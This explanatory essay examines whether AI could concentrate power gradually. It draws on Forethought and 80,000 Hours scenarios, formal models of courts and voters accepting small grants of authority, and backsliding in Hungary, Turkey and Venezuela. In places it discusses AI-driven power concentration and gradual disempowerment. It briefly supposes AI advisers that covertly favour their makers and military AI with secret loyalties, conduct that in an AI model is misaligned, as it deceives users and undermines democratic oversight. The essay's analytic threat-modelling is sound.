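# How AI could concentrate power gradually, without a sudden leap in capability

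## What it means for power to concentrate slowly

Power concentrates when a small group comes to make the important decisions and nobody else can effectively overrule or remove it. The best-known AI scenarios are sudden, such as a coup that relies on military AI systems, or a single company whose AI improves so fast that neither rivals nor governments can respond. In the slower scenario, governments and firms hand decisions to AI systems over many years, surveillance becomes ordinary, a few suppliers become too difficult to replace, and presidents and ministers gain authority, while at each point too few people see a reason to resist. Researchers disagree about whether a working democracy could lose control of its affairs this way. Much of the evidence comes from political science research unrelated to AI, and most of the work on AI itself is still conjecture.

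Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described a possible end point in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, a country something like the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, but they increasingly delegate the choice to AI systems run by large technology companies. These systems favour candidates who approve of what the companies do. Nobody has a job. Candidates compete to promise the best state handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape much of what people believe.

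Hadshar offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, after her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, said she could not see why people who had fought for the vote would let anyone take it back. In Hadshar's picture, power concentrates without anyone having to give up the vote. The picture starts from an economy in which AI does all the work, which is far from the present one. Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its current level permanently, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

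### The terms

Checks are the institutions and people able to block, expose or reverse a use of power, such as a court that annuls a decree or an official who refuses to carry it out. Hadshar uses a broader definition in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of working notes that draws on exchanges with the researcher Nora Ammann. Besides formal checks such as law and elections, she counts the distribution of money, armed force and the ability to earn a living across many people, which lets other powerful actors push back. She also includes softer checks, such as access to information and the tendency of true claims to be more convincing than lies.

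Power concentration is a lasting state rather than a single victory. Any example has to come from fiction. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, describes an imagined council of officials and AI executives that decides on military AI procurement, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. When the president proposes to block a merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Inequality alone does not meet the definition. A billionaire who buys a newspaper gains great influence, but others can still overrule him if voters can remove the government he supports.

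Power is entrenched once ordinary political means can no longer remove those who hold it. For example, a ruling party might count the votes honestly but decide who may run against it. Removal can be difficult for years before it becomes impossible, and most of the dispute about slow concentration is about those years.

Slow AI progress means that capability and use grow gradually over many years. For example, a tax office might hand one more type of case to software each year for two decades. Fast progress means that AI which automates AI research produces very large gains within months or a few years. For example, one company's system could match human researchers in 2029 and then improve very rapidly, with competitors only months behind. Writers draw the line between slow and fast in different places. In an early note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called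 the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. By this definition, a three-year transition is slow, although it is shorter than a full British parliament.

### Why slowness might protect

Suppose AI improves steadily over thirty years. The first abuses would be small and local, such as a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off or a police force that misuses its cameras. Reporters would find some of them and victims would sue. Legislators would have several election cycles to write rules and fix the ones that worked badly. A firm with a two-year lead would gain little from it, because AI would not change much in two years and competitors could hire the firm's staff and copy its methods. 80,000 Hours points out that most people who are powerful today also stand to lose if a small group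 takes over the important decisions, and that they will try very hard to prevent it if they can tell what is going on.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued early on that if a company developed human-level AI commercially, it would probably license copies to others, and slow progress would give competitors time to catch up. The likely result is what they called a multipolar scenario, in which many powers compete and the balance between them stays close to the existing one. They also expected public concern to spread, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and the amount of work on achieving a good outcome to grow by a factor of hundreds.

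That note offers only limited support, because it was about how to keep very capable AI safe and treated the balance of power as one advantage among several. The two philosophers claimed that advantage only for the short term, and they were unsure whether a multipolar world would be better overall. Competition among the powerful also doesn't necessarily protect everyone else. Hadshar and Qureshi agreed in their conversation for 80,000 Hours that several AI companies could be closely matched and still leave their executives, as a group, with an intolerable share of the decisions.

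The idea that more time offers protection also underlies a prominent AI policy dispute of autumn 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. But a country could have excellent safety measures and still let a few AI suppliers gain control of its politics.

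Hadshar accepts the protective argument for one case. If change really continued at business-as-usual speeds, she told 80,000 Hours, she would expect human institutions to respond in time. She does not expect those speeds. Even without a runaway loop of AI improving AI, she thinks technology will change much faster than it does now and that people will find events much harder to follow. So part of the disagreement is about what "slow" will turn out to mean. The rest is about whether time helps at all, and on that the opposing side has to defend three premises:

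1. Each step is acceptable when people judge it alone.
2. The steps are hard to reverse.
3. AI weakens the people and institutions that would reverse them.

### What the opposing claim needs

A ministry that lets software draft its replies to citizens saves money, and anyone who called this a threat to democracy would look foolish. A party can likewise use an AI system to shortlist candidates, as in Hadshar's illustration, without breaking any law. Political scientists have built formal models of why courts and voters might let such steps pass one at a time. The premise that small steps meet little resistance would be wrong if people regularly saw where a series of them was heading and resisted early.

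A ratchet is a process in which each step is easier to take than to reverse. Once the ministry has dismissed the staff who wrote the replies, it cannot go back just by cancelling a contract, because it also has to find and train people to do the work. But many steps are easy to undo. A legislature can let a surveillance power lapse, and an agency with two suppliers can drop one. We therefore need separate evidence for each mechanism to tell whether it is a ratchet.

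The third premise matters most, because the other two could describe politics without AI. 80,000 Hours argues that today's checks on power suit a world that runs on human labour and in which no actor is vastly more capable than the rest, and that a few people commanding huge AI workforces could get around them. If AI did all economic and military work, strikers would have no labour to withhold and rebels would have little force to use. Well before that, the people who check power might depend on AI for what they know. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar worried less about the general public than about where journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. She also suggests in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* that eroding one check makes the others much easier to erode.

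AI could also help keep power from concentrating. Hadshar hopes that courts and civil society could use AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and that legislatures and investigative reporters will have access to the best models. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might make government more transparent and let citizens decide more questions directly. Nobody has shown which effect will be larger, and all these arguments are about systems that do not exist yet.

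The claim needs all three premises. If people resist early, power stays dispersed. If the steps are reversible, late resistance is enough. And if AI does nothing to weaken the checks, the remaining danger is the ordinary erosion of democracy, which is serious but which countries have faced before. None of the premises is about speed, so a slow pace alone does not refute the claim. Hadshar thinks the loss of a shared understanding of events may matter more in slower worlds, because it takes time to translate into power. Whether slow progress is safer than fast progress on balance is a separate question.

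### The pace in late 2026

Measured capability is rising fast, and probably faster than a year ago. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on a composite index of benchmarks have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, although human researchers remain in control of the work. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration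 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from METR's tests of public models that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress is also uneven. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

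Governments can adopt AI slowly even when its capabilities improve quickly. A new model can raise a benchmark score on the day of its release, while an office has to buy the system, test it, retrain its staff and often change its rules. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made the general point in 2025 that capabilities were advancing too fast for annual reports, but people still needed time to fit AI into their work. Writing for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi listed the obstacles to military adoption: established suppliers who do not want competition, slow procurement and distrust of unfamiliar technology. These arguments are based on how offices behave rather than on measurements of how much AI they use.

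Hadshar found institutions' slow adoption of AI more worrying than reassuring. An institution that has bought little AI has had little practice in vetting it, and competition can end the delay abruptly; she pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She fears that adoption will go "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast". An army or ministry that had waited for years would then adopt AI in one large step instead of several small ones, using a far more capable system than the one it first declined to buy.

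### Plans and drift

The same series of small steps can be deliberate or unplanned. A leader or a firm may be gathering power on purpose and keeping each move small to avoid provoking anyone. Or agencies may cut costs, companies respond to competitors, and voters take the better offer, and these choices together leave control in few hands without anyone intending it.

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* rightly separates whether power concentrates by plan from how fast it concentrates. A clique of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Competing companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, and public judgement could then collapse within months although no one had planned it. To tell planned from unplanned cases, Hadshar asks whether it helps to picture some actor consciously trying to bring the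 outcome about. She concedes that the line between the two is messy and that most scenarios will contain some of both.

The best-known account of drift is "gradual disempowerment", from a paper by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann, David Duvenaud and others. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), its thesis is that humanity will inevitably lose influence if AI can do all human work. This differs somewhat from power concentration, because influence could pass to a great many AI systems rather than to a few people. But both could happen in many of the same ways, and Hadshar sees no need to treat them separately.

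In practice, deliberate and accidental causes can be hard to separate. AI advisers might favour the company that built them because it trained them to or, as 80,000 Hours notes, because nobody thought about how the training would skew them. Users would get the same slanted advice either way, and a company that discovered an accidental bias in its favour might leave it in place. Hadshar leans towards thinking that deliberate accumulation is the greater worry, since powerful people already act strategically and have much to gain, though she is somewhat unsure where the distinction lies. The distinction matters most for remedies. Searching a military AI system for a secret loyalty to its maker may stop a plot, but it does little about gradual disempowerment, which may not involve a plot at all.

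## Why courts and voters may accept each small step

A president who wanted complete control of immigration policy could ask for it outright and risk a refusal. Or she could claim a slightly wider power to detain people at the border, wait for the courts to approve it, and claim a little more the next year. This gradual approach works only if the people who judge the steps one at a time let them pass. Political scientists have studied why they might, using formal models in which each official or voter picks the best available action given what the others are likely to do. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten of these models. None is about AI, and in all ten someone takes the steps deliberately to gain power, so they don't cover cases where power concentrates without anyone planning it.

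### A refusal that lasts forever

*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) models an executive, such as a president, and a court that can refuse her. Her authority over some area of policy is a number *a* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). She starts at 0 and always prefers more. The court, on constitutional grounds, prefers some level *k* below 1.

The amount of authority the court wants the executive to have changes with events. At the start of each period, say a year, the court and the executive both observe a shock *s* before they act. The shock is high in a war or deep recession, low in a very calm year, and zero on average. The court's ideal level of authority for that year is *k* + *s*, and its loss is the squared distance between that ideal and the executive's actual authority *a*, or (*a* − *k* − *s*)².

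The executive then claims a level of authority. If the court upholds the claim, she has that much authority from this year on, because no later ruling can take it back. If the court refuses, it must also refuse every future increase, so her authority stays where it was. Both sides give the future less weight than the present, as measured by a discount factor *b* between 0 and 1. With *b* = 0.9, a loss next year counts nine-tenths as much as the same loss now.

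A court is reluctant to refuse a president a power permanently because the ruling would also limit every future president, including in wars and epidemics that the court knows may come.

### Why a small enough claim passes

Suppose the executive already holds *a* = 0.5, the court would prefer *k* = 0.2, and the year is ordinary, so *s* = 0. The court's loss is then (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 a year. Letting her have 0.51 raises the loss to 0.31² = 0.0961, an increase of 0.0061. Letting her have everything (*a* = 1) raises it to 0.8² = 0.64, an increase of 0.55. The second step is fifty times as large as the first and adds about ninety times as much to the court's loss.

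These losses are for one year, but an upheld claim is permanent. With *b* = 0.9, a loss that recurs every year adds up to ten times the one-year loss, so the court loses about 0.061 in total from the small step. The executive can bring this loss as close to zero as it likes by taking a smaller step.

A court that refuses a claim gives up the chance to expand authority in a future emergency, however small the claim. Upholding a claim does less harm the smaller it is, so there is always a claim small enough that the court would rather uphold it, even in the calmest year.

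The court in this model foresees every later claim and upholds the current one anyway. A court that ignored the future (*b* = 0) would refuse the step from 0.5 to 0.51 in an ordinary year, because it would see a loss of 0.0061 and no benefit to offset it. Howell and colleagues stress that authority can grow in every period because the court looks ahead. This differs from the familiar explanation that people fail to notice where a series of steps is leading.

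### When the court grants everything

If an emergency is severe enough, the court upholds a claim to full authority at once. How severe it must be depends on how permanent full authority compares with authority staying at its present level permanently.

This year, full authority improves the court's position by (1 − *a*)(2*s* − (1 + *a* − 2*k*)), which is positive if the shock is large enough. In later years the expected shock is zero, so full authority is expected to cost the court (1 − *a*)(1 + *a* − 2*k*) each year, and all those years together carry a weight of *b*/(1 − *b*). The court upholds the claim if this year's gain at least equals the later losses. Dividing through by (1 − *a*) and rearranging gives the condition:

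*s* ≥ ((1 + *a*)/2 − *k*)/(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, the numerator is 0.55. The shock then has to reach 5.5 if *b* = 0.9, but only 1.1 if *b* = 0.5, where the court cares much less about the future.

Howell and colleagues assume that shocks larger than 1/(1 − *b*), which here means larger than 10, can happen. However rare these shocks are, an executive at any level of authority may one day face an emergency in which the court would grant her all the remaining authority. She has reason to wait for it, because the court would refuse an excessive claim and she would lose her chance of gaining the rest. She therefore never makes such a claim, the court never refuses her, and the emergency eventually arrives. Her authority therefore reaches 1 in the limit with probability 1.

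In the proof, the small steps matter because they never provoke the refusal that would stop the process. They do not need to add up to anything, and the last stretch of growth can come in a single jump. An example with invented numbers shows how uneven the growth can be. It keeps *k* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9 and assumes that most years are ordinary, but that shocks of 12 and −12 each come one year in fifty on average. It also assumes that the executive always claims as much as the court will allow. Howell and colleagues show that this pattern is stable if the executive does not value the future too highly.

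At 0.51, an emergency that lets the court grant full authority is worth about 6.3 to it, compared with staying at 0.51 forever. A one-in-fifty chance of that next year, discounted, is worth about 0.11. Upholding the step from 0.5 to 0.51 costs 0.061, so the court upholds it. A step to 0.55 would cost 0.325 and preserve a chance worth only about 0.10, so the court would refuse. (Only next year's chance enters the sum, because an executive who claims the maximum every time leaves the court no better off in ordinary years than if it had refused.) The same calculation gives the largest step that the court would accept in an ordinary year from other starting points:

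| Authority already held | Emergency one year in 50 | Emergency one year in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The steps shrink as authority grows, because an executive who can already do a great deal needs less additional authority in a crisis. For the same reason, a court that held an executive back last year will be more generous to her this year. Howell and colleagues call one consequence a "reversal of fortune", in which an executive who has less authority than another today can have more tomorrow.

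### Volatile times

The table's right-hand column shows the result on volatility. If extreme shocks become more common in both directions while the average stays the same, the court becomes more permissive or at least no stricter. More frequent calm years do not offset more frequent emergencies, because the court can grant authority in an emergency but cannot take it back in a calm year. Only the emergencies therefore affect what the court stands to lose by refusing.

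Howell and colleagues use their model to predict that presidents will push harder for authority in Latin America than in the more stable United States, but they do not test this prediction.

Volatility is also the part of the model most relevant to AI. Hadshar expects faster technological change. If that led judges to anticipate frequent upheavals, and they thought a strong executive was the best response, the model implies that they would uphold larger claims of executive authority. Both conditions are conjecture. Some upheavals might lead judges to want less executive authority, for example if a government used AI to spy on its opponents.

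An emergency in one field can also help an executive expand her authority in another. In the appendix to the published paper, Howell and colleagues consider an executive who claims authority over several fields at once. They compare a court that can rule on each field separately with one that must accept or refuse the whole package. If the second court badly wants her to have full authority over epidemic control, for example, she can add a claim over policing that the court would refuse if it could rule on that claim separately.

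### The fear of handing power to a rival

Elections give a president some reason to be careful about expanding her office, because an opponent may soon use the new authority. Howell and colleagues include this in the model by assuming that each politician loses as much from authority in a rival's hands as she would gain from having it herself. Authority still reaches its maximum of 1 unless the incumbent's chance of keeping office falls far enough below one half. This is because she benefits from new authority immediately, while the rival can use it only later and may never get the chance. If she is likely enough to lose, she may prefer to provoke a refusal, which also binds her successor.

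The paper concludes that elections have almost no chance of restraining an American president this way, because incumbents have a well-known advantage. That seems too quick, since the White House changed party in five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024. If we consider parties rather than individual presidents, and count by four-year terms, the chance of keeping office has lately been well under one half. The paper gives no general figure for how far below one half that chance must be for elections to act as a restraint, so the American case is open.

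The appendix also covers a party that usually loses elections. If it wins unexpectedly, it may deliberately claim too much power so that the court will limit the office's powers before the stronger party returns. This can happen only if the party is very likely to lose the next election and cares enough about the future.

*The Politician's Province* (Howell and Wolton, 2018) studies when politicians obtain legal authority first and when they simply act and hope to set a precedent. In Grillo and colleagues' account of that model, a formal expansion of power can help an incumbent win re-election, because voters who dislike the opponent's policies have more to fear if he inherits the enlarged office.

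### Voters who accept a step knowingly

A court can strike down a single measure, but voters usually have to keep or replace the whole government. A voter may therefore dislike a step and still support the leader who took it.

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how small steps can lead to a catastrophe without the people it harms reacting in time. They study democratic backsliding, the removal of constraints that hold elected leaders to account. As Grillo and colleagues describe the model, an incumbent can tilt the system a little further in each period, which makes the incumbent more likely to stay in office against the voters' wishes. Voters in the model value democracy only because it lets them replace a government when someone better comes along.

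Popular and unpopular incumbents both backslide in this model, for different reasons. Voters who find an incumbent very appealing knowingly let him backslide, because they do not expect to want anyone else and so place little value on the power to remove him. An incumbent whom voters will oppose whatever he does backslides because he has no other way to stay in office. In an earlier draft, Luo and Przeworski called the first route "populism" and the second "polarization". Democracy is safe when the competing politicians are neither very appealing nor very unappealing, and even then voters have to let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office.

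Only the first route fits the claim that small steps pass because people accept them. On the second, voters object all along and the incumbent survives anyway, so people may have resisted a small step even if nobody stopped it.

### Voters who cannot tell what a leader wants

Many steps towards entrenchment look like ordinary reforms. A leader who asks for power to dismiss senior civil servants may want to carry out the programme voters chose, or to remove officials who would refuse an illegal order. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg in which the incumbent is either an "ideologue", who wants only strong policies, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Voters see how large a reform he proposes but do not know which type he is.

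Voters in the model support an incumbent as long as his proposed reform stays below a certain size. They tolerate larger reforms if they think closet autocrats are rare, or if they want large policy changes themselves. In one outcome of the model, incumbents who are closet autocrats and those who are not all propose exactly the largest reform that voters will tolerate, so voters can't tell from the proposal which type made it. Voters can then re-elect a closet autocrat and regret it, even though they are strongly committed to democracy and decided sensibly given what they knew.

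In Grillo and Prato's model, an incumbent first takes a step that would allow extreme policies, and voters begin to expect the worst. He then does something milder, which is a relief compared with what they expected, and some of them reward him for it. Suppose a government gives itself the power to close newspapers and then closes none. Readers who had feared for their newspaper are relieved, but the government still has the power. An incumbent who never planned anything extreme may therefore take the step just to be able to back down. Voters' stronger attachment to democracy can even encourage the tactic, because it gives them more to fear at first.

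Like the court, voters worry about emergencies. Gratton and Lee model voters who value liberty but think that only an authoritarian leader can deal with an attack or a disaster. If such shocks are moderately likely, an authoritarian leader eventually wins office, then censors the news so that the danger seems great enough for voters to keep him. He can stay in power after he is no longer needed, possibly forever.

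These models show that voters can let power grow without being foolish or hostile to democracy. They are less useful for predicting when this will happen, because their predictions conflict. In Svolik's model, greater polarization among voters increases support for incumbents who manipulate elections, since voters with extreme views will put up with manipulation to get their preferred policy. But in Grillo and Prato's model, polarization can make backsliding less likely, because voters who care mostly about policy are harder to win over by fear and relief. The review is not a neutral source on the three main models, since each was written or co-written by at least one of the review's four authors.

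### How real courts differ

Howell and colleagues have reasonable evidence for one part of their model. They cite research showing that American federal judges regularly approve presidential actions in wartime that they would strike down in peacetime. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the internment of Japanese Americans. Howell and colleagues also say that courts hardly ever withdraw authority they have already recognised in a president.

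The assumption that a refusal is permanent is much less realistic. The Supreme Court refused to let President Truman keep the steel mills he had seized in 1952, and it ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes in 1974, yet later presidents kept making new claims. Howell and colleagues therefore try a milder rule, under which a refusal blocks only claims larger than the refused one. The court still upholds a small enough claim every year and grants everything it can in a severe enough emergency. But Howell and colleagues can no longer prove that authority must reach 1, except when the executive is very patient or very impatient.

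Real courts also reverse themselves, especially after new judges arrive, and lawyers can argue that an old ruling does not fit a new case. In the appendix, Howell and colleagues give the court some chance each year of revising its precedents. Small claims still pass, and the court grants full authority in an emergency more readily because it may be able to undo the decision later. With the earlier numbers and a one-in-ten chance of revision each year, the shock needed for full authority falls from 5.5 to about 2.9. They do not prove that authority reaches 1 in this version either, and for claims short of full authority they cannot say whether the chance of revision makes the court stricter or more lenient.

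A court's ability to reverse itself is a protection only if the court can still use it after the executive has gained a lot of power. Howell and colleagues concede that absolutism is impossible if a court can take back even full authority, but they expect it to return if full authority is permanent once granted. Control of appointments also matters. According to their appendix, a judge who expects a more executive-friendly successor becomes stricter in the meantime, but the successor then allows more.

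The model's most serious weakness is its assumption that some possible crisis is so bad that judges would accept permanent, unlimited executive power to get through it. A shock above 10 would make the court's ideal level of authority more than 10, on a scale that stops at 1. In the appendix, Howell and colleagues also consider a calmer world, where authority can stop growing before it is complete, depending on how much the executive already has. Suppose the largest possible shock in the running example were 4. An executive holding less than 0.2 could still be granted full authority at once in a severe enough emergency. But an executive holding 0.5 could never get past 0.7, which is still far above the 0.2 that the court prefers, and the court would refuse every further claim once she held 0.6. If she always claimed as much as the court would allow, it would refuse even the smallest step from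 0.5 in an ordinary year.

The model also leaves out legislatures, parties and public opinion, which makes it too pessimistic. It is too optimistic in assuming that every claim comes before a court, since presidents often interpret their own powers on national security without judicial review, as Fallon (2013) points out in *Interpreting Presidential Powers*. Authority also doesn't always seem to move in one direction. *Does Power Always Flow to the Executive?* (Chaisty and Power, 2021) describes shifts in legislative authority between the branches of government from 1976 to 2014 as "oscillations".

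The conclusion that an executive's authority inevitably grows until it is complete does not hold up under these tests. Howell and colleagues softened it themselves, from a "persistent" accumulation of authority in the 2020 working paper to an "often persistent" one in the published abstract. But judges who fear a future crisis, and who would find a refusal hard to undo, still have good reason to let an executive go further than they would like, even when they see where the steps lead. The volatility result is plausible for the same reason, although it comes from the version with permanent refusals. The turnover result is the weakest guide to any particular country, because it depends on how likely incumbents are to lose.

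### Clear lines

In the court model, authority is a smooth scale, and no point on it, whether 0.5 or 0.51, marks a limit. Real constitutions contain sharper boundaries, such as a two-term limit or a fixed election date, which help people resist together. An official who objects to a slightly broader reading of a statute may find that nobody else minds. But if a president cancels an election, the same official can be fairly sure that judges, journalists and other officials have noticed too, and that many of them expect one another to act.

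Several of the models that Grillo and colleagues review support parts of this argument. In Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg's model, voters can sometimes set a limit on reform that separates closet autocrats from ideologues, but the limit also prevents an honest leader from carrying out the policy that voters want. Helmke and colleagues show that two parties can restrain each other if each expects the other to retaliate forever after a first abuse. This works only if neither can gain too much by cheating and both could cheat to a similar extent. The parties presumably also have to agree on what counts as an abuse, which is easier for a cancelled election than for a redrawn district.

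Resistance also depends on whom people believe. In Miller's model, voters cannot see a power grab and must rely on the opposition, which wants to govern, to report one. If the public is quick to protest, the opposition is tempted to raise false alarms, and an incumbent who expects protests anyway has more reason to grab power. A clear line reduces this problem because people can check for themselves whether the leader has crossed it.

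Small steps are most likely to succeed where there is no clear limit to cross, as is the case for much of the delegation to AI. A constitution may state how long a president can serve, but few people could say what share of a ministry's decisions software may make before somebody should object.

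## How elected leaders have weakened checks without a coup

For most of the period after the Second World War, democracies that failed usually fell to a coup. More recently, elected leaders have often weakened democracy gradually, with voters' support. AI played no part in these cases, but they are the best available evidence on whether small steps can dismantle a working democracy, because formal models can only explain why courts and voters might allow it.

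### Coups and executive aggrandizement

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, divides backsliding into six types and finds that three have become rarer: the open-ended military coup, blatant fraud on election day, and the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as President Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. The other three types have persisted or spread: coups in which soldiers promise early elections, as they now usually do; government manipulation of elections long before polling day; and executive aggrandizement.

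In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader stays in office and uses legal means, such as a parliamentary majority or a referendum, to weaken the checks on that office one by one. According to Bermeo, its defining feature is that each change comes from a vote or from a freely elected official, so the leader can claim that the people wanted it.

When an elected leader weakens checks without a coup, opponents lack the clear line to defend that they would have if soldiers seized parliament. Bermeo suspects that changes to electoral law are too obscure to draw crowds of protesters. People understand attacks on judges and journalists more easily, but the leader can dismiss those who protest as a special interest.

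### Three mechanisms in sixteen countries

In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman compare sixteen countries where elected leaders weakened democracy, including Venezuela, Turkey, Poland and the United States, and identify three mechanisms.

Polarization is one condition that helps elected leaders weaken checks on their power. As voters come to see the other side as enemies, moderate parties lose support. A leader who promises to deal with those enemies can then win, and his supporters will excuse much of what he does in office.

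Elected leaders have also weakened checks by controlling the legislature. A president can do much alone, but cannot rewrite laws and institutions unless the legislature agrees. A friendly legislature also stops investigating the executive and approves loyal judges. In twelve of the sixteen countries, backsliding included changes to the constitution, and in seven the government removed the leader's term limits.

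Haggard and Kaufman think that weakening checks in small steps has effects of its own. Each weakened check leaves the others with less protection. A court that the leader controls will not defend a newspaper, and voters without independent newspapers learn less about a rigged electoral law. People also tend to compare each step with the situation just before it rather than with where the country started, so the opposition divides over how serious the threat is.

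The evidence for this last mechanism is the weakest. Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as incremental, so every country in their sample moved incrementally by definition. They also studied only countries where backsliding occurred, so their sample cannot show how often leaders tried small steps and failed, or whether faster leaders would have met more resistance.

### Hungary from 2010

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution without votes from any other party.

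Shortly after the 2010 election, Orbán's government withdrew its advertising from commercial outlets and made them register with a regulator that could fine them or revoke their licences. Outlets risked penalties for content that was not "balanced, accurate, thorough, objective, and responsible". Over the following years, independent owners came under pressure to sell to Orbán's associates, and some went out of business.

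In 2011, Hungary's parliament rewrote the constitution and enlarged the Constitutional Court (which Haggard and Kaufman call the Supreme Court) so that Fidesz could add judges it chose. Further laws gave legal cover for forcing judges to retire, and those who remained could hardly object because they could lose their posts too.

In 2011, a new electoral law in Hungary changed the number of seats in parliament, redrew the districts and gave more weight to single-member districts. There, the party with the most votes takes the only seat, so the largest party usually wins a bigger share of seats than of votes. The law also gave the vote to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who tended to support Fidesz, and made voting harder for Hungarians living elsewhere in Europe and in the United States.

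In 2013, political appointees in a National Judicial Office gained control over choosing judges, and parliament made it possible to override earlier constitutional judgments.

From 2016 to 2018, Hungary's government targeted civil society. It campaigned to drive the Central European University out of the country, then began pushing for financial penalties against groups that helped migrants. Fidesz, the ruling party, easily won the 2018 election amid allegations of fraud and abuse.

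Specialists disagreed about when Hungary stopped being a democracy. Haggard and Kaufman still counted it as one in 2019. That year Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, first lowered Hungary from "Free" to "Partly Free". Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of country experts, now dates the change to 2018. From that year on, it classes Hungary as an "electoral autocracy", a country with multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic.

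Hungary is a weaker example of small steps than its reputation suggests. Most of the important changes came within three years, and Fidesz could have passed nearly all of them at once with its two-thirds majority. That majority probably mattered more than the size of each step. Legality and restraint seem to have helped Orbán most abroad. Haggard and Kaufman argue that other members of the European Union had an excuse to tolerate his government because it did not beat or jail its opponents.

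### Why each step could pass as lawful

Hungary's government could have defended almost any of these changes by pointing to a similar practice in another democracy. Germany's parliament elects constitutional judges, Britain has a broadcasting regulator and single-member districts, and many countries let citizens abroad vote. When a leader with an electoral mandate uses lawful procedures to remove the limits on his own power, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls it autocratic legalism. Ozan Varol uses the term stealth authoritarianism for cases where legal tools that established democracies also have, such as libel law, are used for undemocratic ends.

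Most such laws would probably look acceptable if compared one at a time with laws in other countries. The danger comes from combining them, because a party that chooses the judges, draws the districts and licenses the broadcasters can protect itself at nearly every point where opponents might beat it.

The institutions under attack may also be hard to defend. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won power in Turkey in 2002, and many of its new laws curbed military and civilian elites whose democratic record was poor. Bermeo notes that even critics saw something democratic in these laws. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved two dozen constitutional amendments, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six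 months, more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. The removals were no longer a small step, but by then the government had far more influence over the courts that might have stopped them.

In *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) ask whether Erdoğan was an autocrat at the end of his first term in 2007, at the end of his second in 2011, or only when he became president in 2014. An opposition that cannot tell when a leader has become an autocrat has trouble choosing when to rally people.

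### Resistance that came early and failed

In Venezuela, opponents of Hugo Chávez resisted him early. He won the presidency in 1998, and a new constitution gave him wider powers. When he began to fill independent agencies with loyalists, his opponents organised mass protests and general strikes. In 2002 some of them joined senior officers in a coup that briefly removed him. A strike then crippled the state oil industry, and in 2004 the opposition forced a recall vote.

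Chávez won each time and came out stronger. The coup's civilian leader had announced that he would dissolve the legislature and scrap the constitution, which allowed Chávez to present himself as the defender of democracy and purge the army. He dismissed 19,000 oil workers after the strike. After the recall vote, his majority in congress enlarged the Supreme Court from twenty judges to thirty-two and gave the new seats to loyalists. The opposition then boycotted the 2005 congressional elections, which left him in complete control of the legislature. By Haggard and Kaufman's measure, Venezuela stopped being an electoral democracy in 2006.

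The premise that small steps meet little resistance is too simple. Chávez's opponents resisted fiercely but disagreed about what they were facing, and those who already treated him as a dictator used methods that drove moderates away. This fits the idea that ambiguous steps divide an opposition. It also fits the simpler explanation that Chávez was popular and had oil money to spend. Bermeo argues that executive aggrandizement happens where a majority already supports the leader and the opposition is weak. If she is right, some leaders who appear to have made changes without the public noticing in fact had public support.

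### How many countries are losing democracy

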